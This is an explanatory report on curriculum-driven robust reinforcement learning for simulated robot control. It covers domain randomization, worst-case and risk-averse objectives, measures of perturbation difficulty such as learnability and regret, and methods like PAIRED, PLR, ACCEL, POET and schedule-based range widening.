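# Curriculum-driven robust reinforcement learning: training policies against progressively harder simulator perturbations

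## Why policies are trained in perturbed simulators

Curriculum-driven robust reinforcement learning methods train robot controllers in simulation so that they keep working when the physics changes. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring actions more likely. Doing this on a physical robot is slow and expensive, and a half-trained robot can damage itself or hurt someone, so researchers often train in a physics simulator instead. No simulator matches real physics exactly, so curriculum methods vary the simulated physics during training, starting with small changes and making them larger as the controller learns to handle them.

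In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), a seven-jointed robot arm has to push a square box, 10 cm on a side, to a target spot on a table. The arm receives no information about the box's mass, its friction with the table or its centre of mass, which the experimenters shifted by swapping steel bolts inside the box. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, in this case a neural network that takes in the joint positions and velocities, the position of the box and the goal, and outputs joint accelerations 50 times a second. An *episode* is one run of the task from reset to success, failure or time-out, and the *return* is the total reward, often discounted, that the policy collects in one episode. The *success rate* is a cruder measure, the share of episodes that meet a stated condition, which here is that the box ends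 up within 3 cm of the goal.

A *simulator parameter* is a number that sets the simulated physics or sensing, and it must be chosen before training can start. This task has 17 that matter: the box's mass, its friction against the table, its centre of mass, and the damping and friction of each of the seven joints. The *nominal setting* is the best single guess at all their values, and a *perturbation* is a departure from it. Tiboni and colleagues trained policies with the parameters fixed and then ran them on the real arm, a step known as *sim-to-real transfer*. The policies succeeded in 4 of 30 trials.

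The mismatch behind such failures is called the *reality gap*. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces it to many sources. Simulators treat flexible parts as rigid and reduce contact to a few points. They also usually leave out the battery, whose voltage drops and reduces motor torque just when the robot accelerates hardest. Training makes the problem worse, because a policy can earn a high return by exploiting simulator errors. The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the *performance gap*, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, which is the difference between the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ in simulation and in reality. On this view, an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer.

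Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce tolerant policies, though. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested two of the strongest algorithms of the time on simulated control tasks with added real-world difficulties. When they combined several difficulties in one task, performance collapsed quickly, even when the difficulties were mild.

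### Three things to ask of a policy

Write $\xi$ for the vector of simulator parameters (17 numbers, for the box) and $\Xi$ for the set of values it can take. Each $\xi$ gives one simulator. The whole family shares the same states, actions and, in the simplest case, the same reward function; what differs is how the state changes in response to an action. The expected return of a policy in one member of the family is

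$$J(\pi,\xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi,\xi\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. A distribution $p(\xi)$ expresses how likely each setting is, or how much one cares about it.

"Robust" can now mean at least three things. One may want a high average return:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right].$$

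One may want a high return in the worst fraction $q$ of cases:

$$J_{q}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\,\middle|\,J(\pi,\xi)\le y_q\right],\qquad \mathbb{P}\left(J(\pi,\xi)\le y_q\right)=q.$$

Or one may want a high return in the single worst case:

$$J_{\text{min}}(\pi) = \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi,\xi).$$

The middle objective is the conditional value at risk, which *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) brought to the training of neural-network policies as a softer version of the worst case. At $q=1$ it is the average, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. *EPOpt* uses $\varepsilon$ for this fraction, but this report uses $q$ because other authors use $\varepsilon$ for the radius of an uncertainty set, the set of possible dynamics over which one takes a worst case.

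These can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose the box meets five equally likely levels of table friction, and two policies earn the following returns (the numbers are invented):

| Friction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Average | Mean of worst two ($q=0.4$) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 30 | 25 | **68** | 27.5 | **25** |
| Policy B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 20 | 54 | **37.5** | 20 |

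Policy A wins on average because it is excellent on slippery tables, while Policy B wins on the worst two-fifths of settings because it still works at friction 0.4. On the single worst case, A is ahead again by 5 points, though neither policy does well there. The pure worst-case criterion is awkward because it depends entirely on one setting. If friction 0.5 were an *infeasible setting*, meaning one in which no policy can do the task, both policies might score zero there and the criterion could not separate them.

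Training a policy on its worst episodes can greatly raise its low-end returns while only slightly reducing its average return. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Their algorithm draws 240 settings, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy on only the worst fraction $q$ of the episodes. With $q=1$, the mean return over a grid of test settings was 3224 and the 10th percentile was 1354. With $q=0.1$, the mean fell about 5%, to 3063, while the 10th percentile rose to 2848. Reducing $q$ to 0.05 lowered both, to 2889 and 2633. A policy trained only at the average parameter values had a mean of 1710 and a 10th percentile of 414.

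Learning became unstable when $q$ was small from the beginning. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that this happens because an algorithm that mostly penalizes bad episodes restricts the exploration needed to find good ones. They therefore ran the first 100 of 200 iterations at $q=1$ before switching to the harder objective.

### Domain randomization and its dilemma

*Domain randomization* trains a policy with simulator parameters redrawn from a distribution, usually for each episode. The distribution currently in use is called the *training range*. In its basic form, the method maximizes the average, the first of the three objectives. It is older than deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 1995 work by Jakobi and others, who added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators and achieved arguably the first sim-to-real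 transfer in robotics. Newer methods mostly vary the simulator's parameters directly.

The convention of drawing parameters once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification, as Muratore and colleagues acknowledge, but there are practical reasons for it. Redrawing them at every step would greatly increase the variance and can produce physically implausible states. For example, if the sizes of stacked cubes change mid-episode while their positions stay fixed, the cubes will either overlap or hang in the air.

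Choosing the width of the perturbation range is difficult. A policy trained on too narrow a range is brittle. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hoppers at single torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and each fell over when its mass differed only slightly from the one it had trained on. A hopper trained on masses drawn from a bell curve centered on 6 did well across the whole span of masses.

If the range is too wide, the policy may become cautious, since one way of acting has to serve settings that call for different ones. Or it may learn nothing. In the box-pushing experiment, Tiboni and colleagues also trained ten policies on the full width of all 17 parameters from the start. None learned any useful behaviour: the success rate was 0.02% in simulation and 0% on the real arm, against 60% on the real arm for their own method of gradual widening. (Measured by success rate, the fixed-range policies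 have almost no performance gap. They fail equally in both places, so a small gap is worth wanting only alongside good performance.)

Training can succeed even when parameters vary widely from the start. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck while randomizing 95 parameters from the first episode, some over very wide ranges. Joint damping, for example, varied from one-fifth to twenty times its default value. Their best policy reached the goal in 89% of real trials. However, they used about 100 million simulated samples and several aids to learning, and a range that is too wide for one training setup can be manageable in another.

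### When nearly every episode fails

A reinforcement learner generates its own training data, so the quality of the data depends on how well it performs, unlike in supervised learning, where the examples are collected separately. If the learner fails everywhere, its data consist of failures, which may contain very little information about what to do instead.

A simple policy-gradient algorithm, which nudges the network's weights $\theta$ after each batch of episodes, makes the problem visible. The update is

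$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{k} (R_k - b)\,g_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the return of episode $k$, $b$ is a baseline such as the average return of the batch, and $g_k$ is the direction in weight space that makes the actions of episode $k$ more probable. Episodes better than the baseline pull the policy towards their actions and worse ones push it away. When all episodes fail with the same return, every $R_k - b$ is zero and the update vanishes.

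That is close to what happens with a *sparse* reward, which depends only on whether the task is done. In the puck task, the reward was −1 at every step until the puck lay near its target, so a failed episode received only −1s, whatever the arm had tried. At a success rate of 0.02%, about 95% of 240-episode batches contain no successes. Peng and colleagues got around this with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed episode as if the place where the puck ended up had been the goal.

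A smoother reward is not always enough to get learning started. The box task rewarded every centimetre of progress, but the policy earned none of that reward until it moved the box. Tiboni and colleagues observed that high joint friction and damping made it harder for the policy to start earning reward from pushing, especially early on. The reward function also penalized large accelerations, which presumably gave a policy that hadn't yet discovered pushing some incentive to keep still. Policies trained on the full range failed to learn even though it included easy, low-friction settings. This is the main argument for a curriculum, which starts with settings where some episodes succeed and uses what the policy learns there to make the next settings learnable.

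### Why the policy needs a memory

The value of $\xi$ is available as a list of numbers in a simulator but not on the real arm. Two boxes can look identical, sit in the same place and need different pushes, so the current observation doesn't determine the right action. But a policy that keeps a record of recent observations and actions can use the box's response to a push. If the box swings to the left when the arm pushes it straight, its centre of mass is off to one side, and the policy can correct for that. Tiboni and colleagues saw this happen on the real arm within the first moments of contact, when a slight touch set the box turning and the gripper promptly moved across.

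The policy becomes $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the current observation and $h_t$ the history of earlier observations and actions. Memory eases the dilemma about width because the policy can probe first and then specialize, instead of having to settle on a single compromise as it would without memory.

Peng and colleagues compared four designs on the real puck task. A recurrent network (an LSTM, which carries memory from step to step) succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A network given the last eight states and actions as extra input succeeded in 70% of 20, and a memoryless network in 67% of 12. A memoryless network trained without randomization never succeeded in 10 trials. With samples this small, the 70% and 67% rates are indistinguishable, and even the recurrent network's lead is only suggestive. The experiment does establish that randomization made the difference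 between some success and none.

Policies with memory can also be hard to train. When Tiboni and colleagues added components one at a time to a closely related method, giving the policy a history of observations sometimes made learning worse. The history helped reliably only when the value network, which estimates future return, received the true $\xi$ during training, as it also had in Peng and colleagues' work. The policy never receives $\xi$, and the value network is not needed after training, so the real robot's $\xi$ can remain unknown.

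### Physics, not doctored observations

Curricula over simulator parameters address physical changes, such as a change in friction, that alter what the same push does and may require the policy to push differently. A different line of research looks for small, deliberately chosen changes to a neural network's input that make its output go wrong. Those changes affect only what the policy observes, not the box, table or arm, so the policy should act as it would have without them.

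The border isn't perfectly clean, because ordinary sensor noise is a simulator parameter like any other. Training without this noise cut the real-world success rate of Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy from 89% to 25% (in 12 trials), and fixing the time between actions, their stand-in for delay, cut it to 29%. An adversary that picks the most damaging false reading at each step falls outside the border.

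### The loop that the methods share

Gradual methods differ in nearly every detail, but they have a common skeleton:

1. Start with a training range close to the nominal setting, or to some other setting where the policy can earn reward.
2. Sample parameters $\xi$ from the current range and run episodes with them.
3. Train the policy on those episodes.
4. Measure how well the policy now does, by its return or its success rate, over the whole range or at chosen points such as its edges.
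5. Widen the range if the result is good enough, hold it if the policy needs more practice, or retreat to an easier range if performance has dropped too far. (*Widening* means admitting perturbations further from the nominal setting.)
6. Stop when the range reaches a preset limit, when it cannot grow without breaking the performance requirement, or when the computing budget runs out.

Not every method has every branch. A fixed schedule widens without measuring anything, and some methods can never retreat.

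A low score in step 4 is hard to interpret because the policy may need more training or the task may be impossible. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a cart on a frictionless slope has to hold itself in place by pushing against gravity. If its maximum push is $a_{\text{max}}$ and its weight is $F_g$, it can do so only at angles up to $\arcsin(a_{\text{max}}/F_g)$, which is 30 degrees for a cart that can push with half its weight. A cart that fails at 25 degrees needs more training, but no amount of training will help at 35 degrees, and further episodes there are wasted or harmful. This limit can be calculated for the cart but not for a robot arm with 17 unknown parameters, and a failure rate alone doesn't show whether the arm is past it.

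## How the difficulty of a perturbation is measured

In a curriculum, the difficulty of a perturbation can mean how far it moves the simulator from the nominal setting or how badly the current policy performs under it. The distance can be computed from the simulator parameters alone, without running any episodes. The policy's performance takes episodes to estimate and changes whenever the policy does. The two measures often disagree. In experiments by Rajeswaran and colleagues, hoppers fell over after slight changes in torso mass, but when *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) scaled the shin masses of a simulated two-legged runner from a fifth of normal to double, the runner's returns didn't fall.

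### How far the simulator has moved

The usual summary of a training range is its entropy. If each of $d$ simulator parameters varies independently and uniformly between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, the entropy per dimension is

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(u_i-l_i),$$

with natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per dimension. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the geometric mean of the widths.

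Suppose the friction of a box varies from 0.2 to 0.4 and its mass from 0.3 to 0.7 kg. The widths of these ranges are 0.2 and 0.4, so $H = (\ln 0.2 + \ln 0.4)/2 = -1.26$. $H$ is negative because the typical width is below 1. Raising the upper mass limit to 0.8 kg increases the second width to 0.5 and $H$ to −1.15.

The value of $H$ depends on the units. With mass in grams, the original widths are 0.2 and 400, and the same range has an entropy of 2.19 instead of −1.26. Widening the range still adds 0.11, so changes in entropy are meaningful within one task, but comparing values between two tasks requires the same parameters on the same scales. A parameter with zero width is a bigger problem, because $\log 0$ is minus infinity, which makes the whole average minus infinity however widely the other parameters vary. A curriculum that starts exactly at the nominal setting therefore starts with an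 entropy of minus infinity.

Entropy also doesn't depend on where a range lies. The earlier cart can push with only half its weight, so it can't hold itself on slopes above 30 degrees. Training slopes of 0 to 20 degrees and 20 to 40 degrees have the same entropy, but half of the second range is impossible for the cart. Swapping the widths of two parameters also leaves the entropy unchanged, even if one parameter strongly affects the policy's performance and the other has no effect.

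A distance from the nominal setting at least records location. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, compared obstacle courses by dividing each of five terrain parameters by a maximum value, taking the Euclidean distance and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$. Flat ground then lies exactly 1 away from a course with everything at its maximum. This removes the units but puts a judgement in their place, namely that a full-scale change in roughness counts as much as a full-scale change in gap width. (The robustness budget $\varepsilon$, which a later section covers, is also a distance, but between dynamics.)

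### How well the policy copes

The simplest measure of a perturbation's difficulty is the policy's success rate $p(\xi)$ at that setting $\xi$. The fraction of successes over $n$ episodes estimates this rate with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With ten episodes and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so small batches can only roughly sort settings by difficulty.

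*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) ranks settings by *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate in a setting. The score comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and others. It multiplies the chance of getting a successful episode to learn from, $p$, by the room left for improvement, $1-p$. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always fails or always succeeds, so a low success rate alone doesn't make a setting worth practising.

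The simple policy-gradient update gives another reason to use this score. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline $b$ equals $p$, then $p(1-p)$ is the average of $(R_k-b)^2$, the squared weight on each episode in the update. The full-range box-pushing policies succeed 0.02% of the time, which puts this average at about a thousandth of its maximum.

This form of learnability requires a binary outcome. For graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns over repeated runs of the same setting, though they don't test it. A possible problem is that random noise also produces variance that practice can't remove.

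*Learning progress* is the recent change in performance at a setting:

$$LP_t(\xi) = \hat J_t(\xi) - \hat J_{t-\Delta}(\xi),$$

where $\hat J_t$ is the estimated return at training time $t$ and $\Delta$ is some interval. The absolute value is often more useful, since a setting at which the policy is getting worse may need practice again. Continuous parameters almost never take exactly the same values twice, so in practice the comparison is with earlier episodes at nearby settings. It is also noisy, because subtracting two independent estimates adds their variances. One method of this kind, ALP-GMM, describes the parameter space with a mixture of bell curves and samples from the regions where absolute learning progress is high.

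*Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable return:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\xi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)-J(\pi,\xi).$$

In the invented friction table of the previous section, Policy A earned 30 at friction 0.4 and Policy B earned 55. If 55 is the best that any policy can do there, Policy A has a regret of 25. In principle, regret handles infeasible settings well, because it is zero where every policy earns the same failing return. But calculating it requires the best achievable return at every setting, which nobody knows for a realistic task.

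### Using the scores to choose training settings

*Unsupervised environment design* is a family of methods for scoring candidate environments and training on the promising ones. In this literature, a *level* is one fully specified environment, such as a maze, a stretch of terrain or a vector $\xi$.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated regret by training a second policy (the antagonist) alongside the policy of interest (the protagonist). In their method, PAIRED, a generator proposes a setting, and each policy runs several episodes in it. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist receive this difference as reward, while the protagonist receives its negative.

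The generator gets no reward for an impossible setting if both policies fail equally. If the task also rewards speed, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest setting at which the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails, because the antagonist finishes quickly there. As the protagonist improves, the easiest such setting gets harder, which produces the curriculum.

Dennis and colleagues compared this with a *minimax* adversary, whose reward is the negative of the policy's return. Both adversaries applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated hopper. A cap on the torques rose from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to all of it over 300 iterations, after which no further constraint applied. The minimax adversary then drove the return to zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED kept the task solvable, and its policy coped better with unfamiliar masses and frictions.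 In a hand-designed labyrinth not used in training, PAIRED policies succeeded in 40% of 50 trials, minimax policies in 10% and policies trained on random layouts in none. However, the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If a setting is feasible but neither policy has learned it yet, the estimated regret is also zero.

*Prioritized Level Replay*, or PLR, does without the second policy. It draws settings at random, runs the policy on them, stores the high-scoring ones and returns to them with a probability that depends on their score and on how long ago it last used them. Its scores rely on the value network's predictions, $V(o_t)$. Write $\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$ for the prediction error at step $t$. The two common stand-ins for regret are *positive value loss* and *maximum Monte Carlo*:

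$$\text{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max\left(\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\,0\right),\qquad \text{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\right).$$

$\lambda$ controls how much later errors count, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest return so far at that setting. PVL is large when episodes go better than the network predicted, and MaxMC is large when the policy once did much better than the network now predicts.

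Random draws become less useful as the number of parameters grows, because few of them land near the limit of what the policy can do. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by introducing ACCEL, which makes small random edits to settings that have already scored highly and scores the results.

POET judges difficulty by whether a score falls within an intermediate band, without estimating regret. It keeps a population of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, each with its own policy, so it produces a collection of specialists rather than one robust policy. Once a course's policy scores 200, POET may make altered copies of the course, and a copy enters the population only if it yields a score between 50 and 300. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. When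 Wang and colleagues trained new policies directly on three of the courses that POET had created and solved, the best scores from five attempts on each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to freeze in front of the obstacles to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling. Each of the main POET runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

Accepting only environments with scores in a set range requires a reward that gives partial credit. *Watts* (2022) reports an attempt to use POET on mazes with sparse rewards, accepting mazes with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. After 10,000 loops, about one in 800 proposed mazes had passed, and nearly all the rejected ones were too hard.

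### The stand-ins for regret don't track regret

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether PVL and MaxMC pick out the settings they are supposed to. They used a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal using laser range readings, and collected 2,500 layouts spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it often gave high priority to layouts the policy had already mastered. They suspect this happens because the value network predicts poorly when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

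One method runs the current policy on thousands of random layouts, keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate, and mixes them with fresh random ones. Average success was similar for all methods, but the policies trained this way did better on their worst layouts. Ranking by failure rate, $1-p$, did about as well when unsolvable layouts were filtered out, but poorly when they weren't, because it favoured them. This is fairly good evidence that regret is a sound target and that the problem lies in the approximations.

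Others have since accepted this point. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts $p(1-p)$ for this reason. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also conclude that existing approximations of regret miss challenging levels, but they propose a new approximation, Maximised Negative Advantage, which outperformed the older ones in their experiments.

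### Scoring friction and mass

Most of this evidence comes from mazes and obstacle courses. In *Active Dynamics Preference*, Xu and colleagues apply a similar score to physical parameters. Their method favors settings that training has rarely visited and where the value network's errors are large in either direction. It counts visits by dividing each parameter's continuous range into bins, on the assumption that similar physics gives similar returns. During training, it automatically adjusts the balance between large errors and rare visits according to whether returns on a validation set have risen.

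Four simulated robots were trained with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their defaults and tested with parameters between 0.2 and 2 times their defaults. When only the hopper's foot mass varied, the method drew mostly near-normal masses early in training and more light and heavy ones later, although nobody had programmed that order.

With seven parameters varying at once, the results were modest. The walker's mean return was 2155, against 1738 with uniform sampling, but the standard deviations were above 1000. For the runner and the four-legged robot, the gains over uniform sampling were below 4%. On the hopper, *EPOpt* did better, at 1038 against 956. Uniform sampling did surprisingly badly when only one parameter varied and it hardly affected the task, such as the runner's shin mass. Xu and colleagues attribute this to unstable value estimates, though they don't isolate the cause.

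### Two approaches from 2026

Liu and Chen (2026) observe in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* that it is often obvious which changes make a setting harder, such as adding obstacles or widening a gap. Their method, PATH, represents this as a graph in which each arrow leads from an easier setting to a slightly harder one. Training follows many paths through the graph in parallel, and a path advances when the policy's mean return at the current setting reaches a threshold. In the first phase, PATH chooses among the next settings at random and abandons any path that uses up a fixed number of tries. In the second, it concentrates on settings with high PVL scores and starts several paths from each one the policy masters.

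On the two-legged walker, where eight numbers describe the terrain, PATH reached about 90% of the normalized return on five held-out classes of terrain after 20,000 updates, while ACCEL stayed below 60%. On 1,000 settings drawn uniformly from the whole space, PATH solved 11%, ACCEL 4%, PLR 2% and plain random training 1%.

| Mazes, after 20,000 updates | Random | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
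| Solved, of 1,000 random layouts | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

In the maze, PATH never left its random first phase, so its improvement came from following the order of difficulty and waiting for mastery, without a regret estimate. The second phase did matter on the walker. The random phase alone improved quickly and then levelled off, while the PVL-guided phase alone was slow at first and took nearly twice as long per update.

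Ray (2026), in *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, measures difficulty by the slope of the predicted return. The lower limits $l_j$ stay fixed and the upper limits $u_j$ move. To draw a setting, the method picks a random fraction $z_j$ between 0 and 1 for each parameter $j$ and computes

$$\xi_j = l_j + z_j\,(u_j-l_j).$$

It then averages the value network's predictions over 200 such settings. Since $u_j$ appears explicitly in the formula, one can differentiate that average with respect to each upper limit. Where the derivative is negative, widening would lower the predicted return, and the method raises that limit by a step proportional to the slope. Elsewhere it holds. The value network receives all the parameters together, so the slope for one can depend on the current range of the others. (In these experiments the policy also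 receives the parameters, which a real robot usually would not.)

Ray tested this on a racing car, varying road curvature and obstacle frequency, and on a walker, varying friction, pits and slope. Each method was trained for a million steps with five random seeds, and the final test used 500 settings from the full ranges.

| Mean return ± standard deviation | Racing car | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting only | 540 ± 178 | 90 ± 144 |
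| Full range from the start | 557 ± 174 | 111 ± 132 |
| Limits rise at a fixed rate | 617 ± 166 | 117 ± 142 |
| ALP-GMM (learning progress) | 508 ± 148 | 116 ± 139 |
| Slope of predicted return, best version | **650 ± 134** | **127 ± 136** |

The lead over a fixed schedule is small relative to the spread, at 33 points on the car and 10 on the walker. It also depends on choosing a different version of the method for each task. On the car, the method needed an extra penalty on abrupt changes in the training settings. Without that penalty, its return was 448, the lowest of all the methods Ray tried. On the walker, the same penalty reduced the return from 127 to 112. The fixed schedule also had fewer collisions per run on the car (0.39 against 0.60) and trained about an hour faster.

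### Three awkward cases

These measures differ in how they rate settings that no policy can handle, settings that are far from the nominal one but easy, and settings that combine two changes that are harmless separately but hard together.

| Measure | Infeasible | Distant but easy | Hard only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Rises as the range admits it | Rises | Blind to the interaction |
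| Failure rate, $1-p$ | **Highest possible score** | Near zero | High |
| Learnability, $p(1-p)$ | Zero | Near zero | High, unless the policy always fails |
| Absolute learning progress | Zero, apart from noise | Zero once mastered | High while performance changes |
| Exact regret | Zero if all policies fail equally | Near zero | High if a better policy exists |
| PAIRED's estimate | Zero, **or positive if returns are noisy** | Near zero | High if the antagonist copes |
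| PVL and MaxMC | Near zero once $V$ is accurate | Often too high in practice | Depends on the accuracy of $V$ |
| POET's band | Rejected, **unless partial credit is enough** | Rejected only above the upper limit | Accepted if the score is intermediate |
| Slope of predicted return | **Can widen towards it** | Little or no widening | Detected if $V$ has learned it |

The bold entries mark impossible perturbations that a measure scores as useful. The cart fails every time on a 35-degree slope, so the failure rate, $1-p$, is 1, its maximum. The minimax adversary has the same problem.

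PAIRED's error is less obvious, and comes from comparing the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's average. Suppose a setting is impossible and both policies do equally badly, with normally distributed returns that have a standard deviation of 10. The best of five antagonist episodes will then exceed the protagonist's average by about 12 points, and the generator receives that difference as a reward. The problem disappears if failure always gives a reward of exactly zero.

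POET's band can admit an impossible course because the walker earns reward for distance covered. If the impossible gap is near the end, the walker may still earn more than 50 points before reaching it. The slope of predicted return is steepest where performance collapses, which happens at the border of the feasible region. Ray's update has no minimum return, so only each parameter's preset maximum and a shrinking step size limit it.

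Distant but easy settings are less harmful. Including them raises entropy, so a curriculum that reports only entropy could look impressive after widening only the shin-mass range. Ray's rule has the opposite problem. Under this rule, a flat predicted return gives no reason to widen a range, so an easy parameter may keep a narrow one.

Measuring the difficulty of combined perturbations is mainly a sampling problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy succeeds 90% of the time on a slippery floor, 90% with a delayed motor and 40% with both. Learnability is 0.09 for each change alone and 0.24 for the pair, so the score correctly favors the pair, but only if training samples it. Under uniform sampling, 1% of episodes fall in the top tenth of both ranges. A table of scores also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 40 bins per parameter, it needs 1,600 cells for two parameters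 and about 164 billion for seven.

Learnability, learning progress and exact regret can all be zero for either a mastered setting or an impossible one, so a curriculum also needs the success rate to tell them apart. PATH's limit on tries keeps a setting with no successes from using up the whole training budget, but it doesn't show whether that setting is impossible. The 89% of walker settings that PATH left unsolved may include impossible terrain and terrain that needed more practice.

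## Moving the limits of each range: preset schedules and automatic domain randomization

Even with a good measure of difficulty, someone has to decide when to widen a training range and by how much. The simplest rule ignores the measurements and widens with the number of training steps. To move an upper limit from $u_0$ to $u_{\max}$ over $T$ steps, it sets the limit at step $t$ to

$$u(t)=u_0+(u_{\max}-u_0)\,\min\left(1,\frac{t}{T}\right).$$

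### Following the clock

*A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (Feng, Leung and colleagues, 2026) uses ramps of this kind to train robot hands to use scissors and screwdrivers from a single human demonstration. Gravity rises gradually from zero to full strength, which helps with tasks that involve picking something up. Without gravity, a tool can't fall out of a loose grip, so the policy can practise moving it before it can lift it. Random pushes on the hand and the tool also grow stronger during training. The pushes move away from the nominal setting, as most curricula do, but gravity starts at an unrealistic setting and ends at the nominal one. The gravity ramp changes a single value, so training ends with one gravity setting rather than a range.

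The trained policies succeeded in at least 98.7% of simulated episodes on all four pairings of a tool with a hand. On the real hands, they succeeded in 9, 10 and 9 out of 10 trials on three pairings and in none on the fourth. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure on the fourth to motors that outside forces can't turn and an inaccurate model of the scissors. Stronger simulated pushes wouldn't obviously help with either problem. The main experiments compare ways of copying the human motion onto the robot hand, so they don't measure what the ramps contribute. But they suggest that the ramps aren't sufficient, because a baseline with the same reinforcement learning settings but a cruder copy of the motion never succeeded in more than 3.1% of simulated episodes.

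A related kind of curriculum gives the policy help and then withdraws it. In *EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026), a virtual controller at first guides an object along the demonstrated path. With this help and some extra rewards, two exploration methods did about equally well in most settings. Without the help or the extra rewards, the better method scored 0.80 for tracking a box and the other scored 0.46. A curriculum can apparently make up for weak exploration, although the extra rewards may also have contributed, since the comparison removed both together.

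To widen a range by step count, the designer must know in advance which changes make the task harder and how fast the policy will learn. The designer is more likely to be wrong about the learning speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the range reaches full width after 50,000 steps. One run learns the easiest version of the task by step 20,000, when the range is at 40% of its full width, and has 30,000 steps to adapt to the rest. Another run, identical except for its random seed, would have needed 60,000 steps to learn the easiest version. It therefore faces the full range before it has learned the basic task, which the curriculum was supposed to prevent.

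A preset schedule also doesn't adjust when training goes wrong. In Dennis and colleagues' hopper experiment, the schedule did not lower the torque cap after the minimax-trained policy collapsed. But a preset schedule needs no test episodes, and a well-chosen one can do nearly as well as an adaptive method, as Ray's fixed-rate schedule did on the racing car.

### Waiting for success

A small change removes the worst of this. Let $t_0$ be the first step at which the policy's estimated success rate $\hat p_t$ reaches a target $p^*$, and start the clock there:

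$$t_0=\min\{t:\hat p_t\ge p^*\},\qquad u(t)=u_0+(u_{\max}-u_0)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\max(t-t_0,\,0)}{T}\right).$$

With a target of 70%, the fast run above might start widening its range at step 20,000 and the slow one at step 60,000, both after mastering the easiest version. A run that never reaches 70% stays at the starting range until the budget runs out. That failure is easy to see, and it is probably better than a policy that has learned nothing from a very wide range.

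However, the rule checks the policy only once. After $t_0$ the range widens on schedule even if the policy doesn't keep up, and a lucky batch of episodes can start the schedule too soon. One can add a check before every increase, as PATH does along its paths through a graph of settings, but a rule that can only wait or advance still cannot undo a mistaken increase.

### Promoting and demoting single robots

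Simulators for legged robots often run thousands of robots side by side, which allows a different rule. Each robot has its own difficulty level, and the distance it walks in an episode determines its next level. Suppose that level 0 is flat ground with good grip, and that each further level is rougher and more slippery. A robot is commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s for 20 seconds, which would take it 10 metres. If it covers more than 8 metres, it moves up a level; if it covers less than 5, it moves down; otherwise it stays. (These numbers are invented too.) A robot that walks 8.6 metres at level 3 starts its next episode at level 4. If it falls there after 4 metres, it goes back to level 3.

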